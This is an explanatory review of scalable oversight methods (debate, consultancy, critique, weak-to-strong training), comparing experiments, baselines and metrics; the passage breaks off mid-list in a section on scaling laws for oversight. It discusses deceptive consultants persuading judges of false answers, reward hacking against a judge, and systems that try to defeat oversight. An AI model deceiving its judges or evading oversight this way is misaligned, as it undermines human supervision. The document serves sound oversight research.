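# Which task properties predict whether scalable oversight methods will help

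## The methods, the baselines and the properties under test

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. The term also covers methods meant to help a weaker supervisor, human or model, evaluate or train a stronger system. Researchers have mostly tested four: debate, in which two AI players argue before a judge; consultancy, in which only one player argues; critique models, which point out flaws in an answer; and weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from labels produced by a weaker one. Each helps on some tasks and fails on others, so anyone who wants to use them needs to predict where they will help from properties of the task or of the pairing of task and judge.

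### Why the supervisor may be the weaker party

Developers shape language models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes it towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot, training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not be.

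Some tasks are too large for a person to supervise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably certify as safe to run. Supervisors may also lack the training a task requires. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) concerns users who commission software but cannot fully state what they want or verify what they get. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that span specialisms, so no single expert can solve them, though each can often rule out some of the options. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, starts from the premise that AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, which would make supervision difficult in general.

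The supervisor can also be a model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the scores. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) think developers may well use the previous generation of models to judge the next (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The judge would then be older and usually weaker than the model it judges.

An experimenter cannot score a method on questions that nobody can answer. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching. The experimenter chooses a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then tests whether the first group, with the model's help, can reach the judgements of the second. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a detailed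 version. The non-experts may use the untrustworthy model however they like, but they get nothing from the experts, not even existing written material, until the experts mark the result at the end.

Later experiments mostly use a simpler form. Bowman and colleagues themselves replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions whose answers they already had, and let participants talk to the model without retraining it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also replaced the non-experts with language models, most of them weaker than the model they were judging. This leaves a weak judge, a stronger system, and an answer key that the experimenter uses only for scoring. Experimenters keep the key out of training because a developer who had one would train on it directly and need no judge. Relying on a key confines most experiments to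 tasks with known answers, but the need for oversight is greatest on what Cotra called fuzzy tasks, which have no agreed procedure for deciding whether an output is right.

### The methods on one coding question

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Its function sorts the list and returns the middle item, or the upper of the two middle items when the list has an even number of items. Given 7, 1 and 4, it correctly returns 4. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3, although the median is 2.5. A judge has to decide whether the function is correct and may not notice this error.

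*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two players each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks the winner. For the median function, one player defends "the function is correct" and offers the list 7, 1, 4 as proof. The other replies with the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The first may answer that some programmers accept the upper middle item as a median, and the second may reply that the task asked for the ordinary definition. The proposal rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, which later experiments tested.

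Irving and colleagues explain the game's appeal by analogy with the theory of computation. H is a fast checking procedure that stands for the judge, and q is the question. A judge working alone can settle only what H(q) settles. A judge who checks a proposed answer x can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds". If an opponent then replies with y, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) holds". In the median case, x is the function and y is a list of numbers. The judge has to check only the list that the opponent picked because it breaks the function, not every possible list. With more rounds, the game can settle any problem solvable with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, if both sides play perfectly. Human judges are not algorithms, and Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy.

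In a second form of debate, one player proposes the function and the other acts as its critic. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reward the critic with the share of the judge's votes that the proposer doesn't win, so the critic gains from every rejection, even an undeserved one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree, which makes it more of a second checker than an advocate.

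Consultancy is debate without an opponent. In assigned consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate, a coin toss decides which answer the consultant must defend, and the judge may ask questions before giving a verdict. If the consultant is assigned "correct", it will show the judge 7, 1, 4 and avoid lists with an even number of items. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its own side and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the fault in the function is easy to demonstrate, a consultant trained this way does best by demonstrating it.

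With critique assistance, the judge reads the function and a critique model's note on the function's flaws. Nobody has to argue the other side, and the function's author doesn't reply. A good note gives the list 1, 2, 3, 4, but a bad one might falsely claim that the function fails on negative numbers, and the judge has to notice the error.

Weak-to-strong training uses a small model's labels to train a much larger model, and involves no argument. Burns and colleagues first train the small model on true labels, here "correct" or "incorrect" for a set of functions, then have it label a fresh set, where it may overlook even-length lists and pass the faulty median function. They then train the large model on those labels, and another copy of it on true labels to measure how well it could have done. The large model may learn to imitate the small model's errors, but if it already knows what a median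 is, the labels need only draw out that knowledge. Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this set-up may produce results that are too optimistic. Large models may find small models' mistakes harder to imitate than human ones, and their training text already contains human-level work on these tasks but would contain no examples of superhuman work.

### Help compared with what

Whether a method "helps" depends on which of four baselines it is compared with. In direct answering, the judge works without assistance. Kenton and colleagues (2024) have the judge choose between two given answers, while Elasky and colleagues have the judge model solve the problem from scratch and treat the result as a measure of difficulty. In the second baseline, the judge sees only the answer, with no argument for or against it, and gives a verdict. This is the closest to ordinary practice when a language model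 provides the reward. The other two baselines are open and assigned consultancy.

The choice of baseline can change whether debate appears to help. In an invented example, the system knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions, the judge alone gets 70 right, and debate raises the judge's score to 75, a gain of five points over direct answering. A judge who believed every open consultant would score 80, and one who believed every assigned consultant would score 50, so debate does five points worse than the first and twenty-five points better than the second.

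Assigned consultancy is normally the easiest of the four baselines to beat. A coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, so the judge cannot learn anything from the system's own choice of answer, and in half the sessions a capable model makes its best case for a false answer unopposed. Roger describes it as roughly a one-round debate with one side deleted at random. Kenton and colleagues (2024) use this baseline but accept that beating it is weak evidence for debate.

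Michael and colleagues intended consultancy with a randomly assigned side as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model is trying to deceive. A debate researcher who replied to Roger's post added a reason for even odds: if a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. The ranking of the two consultancies can also reverse. If the judge cannot tell a good justification from a bad one, a deceptive consultant will choose the false side whenever it is free to choose, whereas random assignment makes it defend the truth half the time. Open consultancy is therefore the harder baseline to beat when the consultant mostly tries to be right, but an experimenter can learn little from it about a consultant that does not.

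### Scoring the judge and the trained model

For training, the usual summary is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (score with the method − weak baseline) / (ceiling − weak baseline)

If a weak supervisor scores 60%, and the model it supervises scores 70% but would score 80% if trained on true labels, the PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues use the supervisor's own score as the baseline. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use the score of a strong model trained on the judge's unaided verdicts, so PGR figures from the two studies are not comparable. PGR is also sensitive to small changes in score when the baseline and ceiling are close. If they are two points apart, a one-point change in the model's score changes PGR by 0.5.

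Scoring a judge takes more care. Every verdict on a proposed answer falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP), right answers that the judge accepts; false positives (FP), wrong answers that it accepts; true negatives (TN), wrong answers that it rejects; and false negatives (FN), right answers that it rejects. Plain accuracy is the share of TP and TN in the total. Macro-F1 gives a score to each class of answer and averages the two:

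F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 = the mean of the two

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Kenton and colleagues (2026) track the MCC of a fixed judge while they train a model on that judge's rewards. They treat a falling MCC as a sign of reward hacking, in which the model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

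*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of how accuracy can mislead. A judge agrees with every answer it sees, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right. If 60.8% of the answers are right, its accuracy is also 60.8%, which looks like modest competence. Out of 1,000 answers, there are 608 true positives, 392 false positives, and no true or false negatives. F1 is 1,216/1,608, or 0.756, for right answers and 0 for wrong answers, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.378. The MCC formula gives zero over zero, which statisticians treat as 0 by convention.

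Macro-F1 has its own weakness, which a debate researcher pointed out in the comments on the same post. It favours judges who say yes and no about equally often. A judge who flipped a coin for each of those 1,000 answers would score about 0.49 on average. That is 0.11 higher than the judge who always agrees, though neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. Consultancy tends to make judges agree, so a method that only made them agree less often would appear to help. In reply, Elasky and colleagues used Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus one. Its expected value is zero for both of these judges.

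### The candidate predictors

Seven properties are plausible predictors of success. Some belong to the task, others to the pairing of a task with particular models.

| Property | Definition | What it would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Information gap | The system can see material that the judge cannot | Large gains when the system can pass on evidence that the judge can trust; small ones once the judge sees the material |
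| Capability gap | Both see the same material, but the system is better at the task | More to gain as the gap widens, until the judge can no longer follow the arguments |
| Generator-verifier gap | How much better a given model is at checking answers than at producing them | Critics and judges help most where checking is much the easier job |
| Critic-judge gap | How much better the critic is than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones | A critic helps only if this is above zero |
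| Answer checkability | How cheaply and reliably someone can establish that an answer, or one step in it, is correct | Gains where a dispute comes down to a step that the judge can check |
| Headroom | The distance between the judge's unaided accuracy and the best attainable | No method gains much where this is small |
| Shared errors | Supervisor and system make the same mistakes | No gain on the questions that both get wrong |

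These properties overlap, but the median function shows how they differ. A judge who cannot see the code has an information gap, which a debater can close by quoting one line. If the judge can see the code but has forgotten the rule for even-length lists, the gap is one of capability, and quoting the line does not help. The fault is highly checkable, because one list of four numbers exposes it, but that is no use if the critic shares the judge's misconception and never produces the list.

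The generator-verifier gap and the critic-judge gap are the easiest pair to confuse. The first is the difference between how well a single model produces answers and how well it checks them, while the second is the difference between how well the critic and the judge do the same task. Suppose a critic writes correct functions 60% of the time and classifies functions as correct or incorrect with 80% accuracy. Its generator-verifier gap is 20 points. If the judge also reaches 80% accuracy at classifying them from the functions alone, the critic-judge gap is zero.

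## Reading questions where the judge cannot see the text

The simplest way to create an information gap is to hide a document from the judge. Much of the early evidence on debate comes from experiments that did this with one set of reading questions, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Writers read each text in full and then wrote multiple-choice questions about it. The texts average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Human readers answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but people working under tight time limits could answer only half.

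The debate experiments reduce the four options to two, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Several keep only the hardest questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text and everyone got right with unlimited time. Most of the texts are old science fiction stories, so a judge who hasn't read them has little basis for choosing between the answers. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges' initial confidence in either answer was nearly always within five percentage points of 50%.

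### Two null results with the story in view

In the first experiment, the judges could see the full story, but only for 90 seconds. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three supporting snippets from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the snippets for both answers, and some saw the story, the snippets and the arguments. Judges could click on a snippet to go to its place in the story.

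Snippets improved the workers' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. Depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with snippets, and 67.7% to 71.7% with snippets and arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because each writer had argued without answering the other side.

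*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports an experiment in which professional writers added a counter-argument to each opening argument. The 16 judges, the more accurate half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could consult the story. Judges who saw arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the openings and 72.2% after the rebuttals, while judges who saw only the story and the snippets were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. Paying judges more to abstain when unsure lowered all of these figures, but arguments still gave no reliable advantage. Poor writing is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to answer.

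### Four experiments with the story hidden

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, and could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. They reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with assigned consultancy, in which a single consultant had twice the space. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the study. However, a check that allowed for differences between judges gave a similar result.

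When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, debate lost its advantage, and judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and often repeated itself. Consultancy also looked better with GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was worse at deceiving judges. When the consultant defended a wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time with GPT-4 and 60% of the time with humans.

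*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of the language model Claude 2 to debate and to judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. During training, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed near 67%. That blind score was well above chance, which left less room for debate to help. It may have been that high because the questions were selected at random rather than limited to the hardest ones. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

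*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the clearest success with AI debaters. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds. For each speech, the debater wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was 76% with debate, 54% with assigned consultancy and 48% with no help. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

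Debate's 22-point advantage over consultancy with the model judge arose partly because the judge was too easily persuaded. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts until it no longer favoured the consultant. They trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win two-round debates against copies of itself. The judge was still more accurate with debate (77%) than with assigned consultancy (68%). Its accuracy was also four points higher with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated example transcripts. Training consultants to persuade produced no such gain.

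| Experiment | Who argued, who judged | What the judge saw of the story | Exchange | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People, people | All of it, for 90 seconds | One argument each | 68–72% | – | 72–74% with story and snippets |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People, people | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | Argument and rebuttal | 72% | – | 75% with story and snippets |
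| Michael and colleagues | People, people | Quotations | Open-ended, 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | 74% | – |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, people | Quotations | Open-ended, 3.8 rounds on average | 78% | 80% | – |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2, Claude 2 | Quotations | One argument each | 78% after training | – | 67% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | Three rounds | 76% | 54% | 48% with no help |
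| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, people | Quotations | Three rounds | 88% | 78% | 60% with no help |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations | Two rounds | 77% | 68% | – |

### How quotations settle a dispute

A judge who cannot see the story cannot tell an accurate summary from an invented one, so the experiments use automatic quotation checks. In Khan and colleagues' version, a debater marks a passage as a quotation, and a program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees the quotation labelled as verified or unverified and is told to trust only verified ones. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway.

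The check establishes only that the quoted words are in the story, so it cannot detect a genuine quotation that misleads. A strict match may also mark a useful quotation as unverified because of a slip in copying. One of Radhakrishnan's transcripts concerns where a character called Dan took another called Blote. The right answer is a prison, but the argument for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, contained three verified quotations, including one in which Blote admires what he takes to be the assembly area. The best evidence for the prison, a passage about a barred door, failed the match and reached the judge as unverified.

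When a debater quotes a text misleadingly, the opponent is supposed to expose it. In an example from Michael and colleagues, the judge had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells weapons to some Cubans. One debater had to defend the wrong answer, that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation was genuine, and the judge leaned 70% towards that answer. The opponent then quoted later passages, in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' ammunition invoice in a stolen car, where someone finds it. He had been setting them up to take the blame. The judge finished 99% confident in the right answer, noting that this evidence came later in the story and that the other side had not contested it. When a human consultant defended the same wrong answer to a different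 judge, with no opponent to supply the later passages, that judge chose wrongly.

Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. Debate makes it much easier for the judge to get evidence, but it depends on the honest debater finding the right passage.

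### Does debate do more than retrieve evidence?

A less favorable interpretation is that debate is a way of searching a document, and the arguments themselves contribute little. The questions fit this interpretation, since *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for long-text models, reused some of them and reports that most can be solved by extracting paragraphs.

Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, arguments only, and both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments only, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations only, well above the accuracy with both, which was the format used in the main experiment. The arguments appear to have helped the wrong side more than the right one, but Khan and colleagues kept them because they make debates more natural for people to read.

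Arnesen and colleagues added two new versions of consultancy to separate the sources of debate's advantage. In the first, the judge scores a consultant for each answer separately and the experimenter averages the two results, which raises accuracy from 68% under assigned consultancy to 72%. In the second, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant has seen the other's, and accuracy reaches 75%. Full debate reaches 77%, so seven of its nine points of advantage over assigned consultancy do not require rebuttal. The other two may come partly from training, since the debaters had learned to win against an opponent and the consultants had not. Training also nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted.

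The strongest support comes from judges who could read the story. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the full text and no debate, and it scored 92.5%, against 76% for the same model judging debates without the text. Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a judge with neither the text nor a debate and a judge with the full text. Giving the judge the document, where possible, would therefore work better than debate. The human judges in both experiments by Parrish and colleagues could also read the story, and the arguments did not help them. Khan and colleagues also report that debate mostly failed to help when nothing was hidden from the judge, a setting that Kenton and colleagues (2024) studied on a wider range of tasks.

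Defenders of these experiments reply that the full-text judge is there only for measurement. The hidden story stands for knowledge that a supervisor could not acquire in the time available, such as the contents of a large scientific literature. Nobody can simply hand over the document in that situation, so it matters that the human debates run by Michael and colleagues revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. No one has tested whether so small a share would be enough for a much larger body of evidence.

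A second reply is that retrieving evidence is hard when the party doing it wants a particular verdict. Human consultants revealed more of the story than human debaters, 5.8% on average, yet their judges were ten points less accurate. If only the amount of evidence mattered, judges should have been more accurate with consultancy. In debate, two opposed parties select the evidence, so neither can hide a passage that damages its case.

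This second reply is convincing, but it supports debate only as a better form of retrieval, not as a way to help a judge reason about evidence already in view. The best sign that arguments help with reasoning is the three-point gain that Arnesen's judge made from reading both sides together, though neither side had answered the other. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information, and Arnesen and colleagues doubt that hidden text is the best stand-in for a gap in reasoning ability.

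### Why the early experiments found nothing

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their debates worked when the earlier ones had not. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater could always expect to have to defend a lie. Their judges could also ask questions, and could not read the story themselves. Because they changed all three together, along with the debaters, their results cannot show which change mattered.

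Later experiments tested some of these differences separately, and two now look unimportant, at least with AI debaters:

- **Number of turns.** Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. Arnesen and colleagues found one-turn debates as useful as two-turn debates. Neither experiment tested the open-ended format, in which debaters do not know when the judge will stop.
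- **Questions from the judge.** Khan's human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. Model judges did slightly worse when a model asked questions during the debate.

The time limit is also a weak explanation. In a pilot for the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues varied the limit between 60 and 120 seconds, and this had almost no effect on judges who saw arguments. Michael and colleagues describe judges in both earlier experiments as having 90 seconds, but judges in the two-turn experiment had up to five minutes and still gained nothing.

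The evidence on debater skill is mixed. Khan's more persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts, and they also used more verified quotations. Human judges were less accurate when Khan gave them debates between weaker models. Arnesen's training result also suggests that skill helps, though Radhakrishnan saw no strong effect. Skill affects how much debate helps once the story is hidden, but it does not readily explain the early failures. Radhakrishnan's models wrote one argument each, with no rebuttal, and their judge still beat a blind judge by about eleven points after training.

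Access to the story is the most likely remaining explanation, but no experiment isolated it by giving comparable judges the same debates with and without the text. The evidence for it comes from the pattern across studies and from a difference in what each study counted as help. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped a judge who already had the story and the best snippets for each side. The later experiments compared debate with a blind judge or a single consultant, and neither baseline includes evidence chosen by both sides. Khan and colleagues also made a comparison closer to the earlier one, between quotations alone and quotations with arguments, and the arguments again did not help. The early and later results are therefore compatible, because judges benefited from relevant passages chosen for both answers, and the early baseline already included those passages.

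## Weak model judges across nine tasks and widening gaps

Hiding a story from the judge creates a gap that one accurate quotation can close. The supervisor of a more capable system may instead have all the information needed for the answer but find the reasoning too hard to follow. Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, tested debate on both kinds of gap with the same models. Researchers later tested what happens as the gap between judge and system grows.

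### Nine tasks in three groups

Each task contributed 128 questions with two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The groups differ in what the judge can see.

| Group | Task | Content | What the judge cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | Questions about long stories | The story |
| Hidden text | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| Hidden text | GPQA with explanations | Very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
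| Closed | GPQA | The same science questions, with no explanation for anyone | Nothing |
| Closed | MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| Closed | TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing |
| Closed | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles, with a sound and an unsound chain of reasoning | Nothing |
| Closed | GSM8KQA | School mathematics problems, with two short programs, only one of which computes the right answer | Nothing |
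| Images | MMMU | College-level questions about pictures | Nothing |

GPQA appears twice, once with a hidden document and once without, to compare the two conditions on the same questions. The comparison is uneven because quoting an expert's explanation is much easier for a debater than working out the science.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models in the study, argued in all the main debates and consultancies. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words a turn. For each turn, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. In assigned consultancy, each question appeared twice, with the consultant defending a different answer each time. None of the models were trained for these roles, and all four are now far behind the best available.

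### Gains with hidden text, mixed results without it

Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy in all three groups. For image questions, Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in their main text but not in their appendix. Assigned consultancy is easy to beat, so the comparison with direct answering matters more, and its result varied by judge.

| Judge | Capability gap to the debaters | Hidden text | Closed questions | Images |
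|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Largest | No better than direct answering | Worse | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Intermediate | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Intermediate | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

When the judges couldn't read the text, debate helped all but the weakest of the four. All four still did best when they could read it, as the full-text judge had on QuALITY.

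On closed questions, only GPT-3.5 gained, and its p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the exchange, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. They conclude that debate gave a small benefit or none over direct answering.

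The image result provides little evidence about overseeing a stronger system. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so the judge and debaters were the same model given the same picture, with no gap in capability or information.

Gemini 1.5 Pro is also the most useful case for separating the effects of the capability gap and the information gap. When it judged its own debates, there was no capability gap. Debate still raised its accuracy when the text was hidden from it, but lowered its accuracy when nothing was hidden. An information gap was therefore enough for debate to help, even without a capability gap.

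### Why good arguments failed to persuade

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on closed questions in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge had failed to act on it.

The other 12 debates, from TruthfulQA, went wrong for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer exploited a convenient reading. Two failed because the honest side debated poorly, and two because the judge was inattentive. In another, the judge made a logical error, and the last depended on a fact that the judge could not check.

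In the logic puzzles, the right objection reached the judge, but recognising it as right took the same skill as solving the puzzle. In the hidden-story debates that failed, Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater had usually chosen its quotations badly, so the evidence often never reached the judge. The logic-puzzle sample is small and covers one judge, which was as capable as the debaters. A weaker judge would presumably have found the objections even harder to assess.

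Judges did about as well after one turn of the exchange as after three, and about as well when debaters wrote one draft instead of four. Giving judges six worked examples did not significantly help them. Asking them to reason step by step before their verdict had no effect or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the better reasoning in the transcript.

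Kenton and colleagues also suggested that the judges' training was at fault, because developers tune models to answer questions but seldom to weigh two sides of an argument. The post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports a test of this idea on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult closed questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. The experimenters paired each right answer with the wrong answer that another model rated most plausible. They fine-tuned one copy of each judge on 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o, and another copy on the same questions without the debates.

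On 1,000 test questions, the GPT-3.5 judge scored 69.2% without debate, 73.2% with it, and 75.2% when the debaters picked the best of four drafts. GPT-4o mini went from 73.0% to 79.3% with debate, and to 79.8% with the best drafts. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 gained nothing from any debater, which agrees with the earlier results.

The strength of the debaters also mattered. A GPT-3.5 judge gained only half a point from debates between copies of GPT-3.5, but four points from debates between copies of GPT-4o. For GPT-4o mini, the corresponding gains were 4.7 and 6.3 points. These results come from one dataset. Training also failed when the transcripts mixed weak debaters with strong ones, presumably because the judge learned to ignore them. Even so, a null result with an untrained judge does not show that debate cannot help on closed questions.

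### When the system chooses its own answer

Assigning roles tests how well a judge resists a capable advocate. In training, a system would normally argue for the answer it prefers, so Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater defends the answer its model would give unprompted, and the opponent must defend the other answer.

For this, they reused the existing transcripts. They selected the consultancies in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when it answered directly, and in each debate they identified the debater whose answer matched. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions.

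Judges found an open consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. They agreed with the system's choice less often when an opponent challenged it, so they caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

This improvement doesn't show up in overall accuracy because the system is usually right. On hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On closed questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

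A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the system answers 84 of 100 closed questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's answers regardless of whether they are right. The judge accepts 75.6 right answers and rejects 1.6 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 77.2%. With debate, suppose the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 75.2%, but Youden's J, which does not depend on how often the system is right, rises from 0 to 0.3. A developer who trained on the consultancy verdicts would reward 90% of wrong answers, compared with 50% under debate.

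In the same data, judges were worse at resisting a wrong answer when the consultant had chosen it than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that question difficulty explains the gap. An assigned consultant defends wrong answers even on easy questions. An open consultant, which chooses its own answer, is wrong only on questions that were too hard for a strong model, and a weak judge is likely to struggle with those too. If so, experiments with assigned answers overstate how many of a system's real mistakes a judge would catch.

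### Stronger debaters, slightly better verdicts

For debate to keep working as models improve, better debaters should lead to better verdicts. Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of different strengths argue against one another in single-turn debates, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. They gave each debater an Elo rating, a chess score based on a player's wins and losses against rated opponents.

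On hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. On closed tasks, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less between debaters. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the judge depends on the debaters for facts when it cannot see the text, but relies partly on its own view when it can see the full question.

Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer than the wrong one, which is encouraging for debate. Khan and colleagues had found on QuALITY that this advantage grew with the debater's skill. In the wider set of tasks, it grew slightly with skill where text was hidden from the judge and showed no clear trend on closed questions.

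The ratings may partly reflect bias in the judge. GPT-3.5 scored lower than expected from its abilities, and Kenton and colleagues speculate that a Gemini judge gives higher ratings to writing from its own family of models.

### From a rating gap to a chance of success

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to study the size of the gap directly. They set up four games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat oversight, and had models of very different strengths play both parts. Each model received two ratings per game, one for each part. The expected chance that the overseer wins is:

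P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, 10 to the power of 0 is 1, so the overseer's chance is 1/2. If the system is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. If it is 200 points ahead, the chance is 24%. The 400 in the formula is a chess convention. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used 500, which would turn the same 400-point lead into a 13.7% chance, so rating differences from the two studies are not interchangeable.

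A rating in one game says nothing by itself about other abilities. Engels and colleagues therefore compared each game rating with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They treated the Arena rating, g, as a rough measure of general capability and fitted a line with up to three parts:

- **Below a threshold g₁**, the model is too weak to play properly and its game rating stays flat.
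- **Between g₁ and g₂**, the game rating rises by α points for each point of g.
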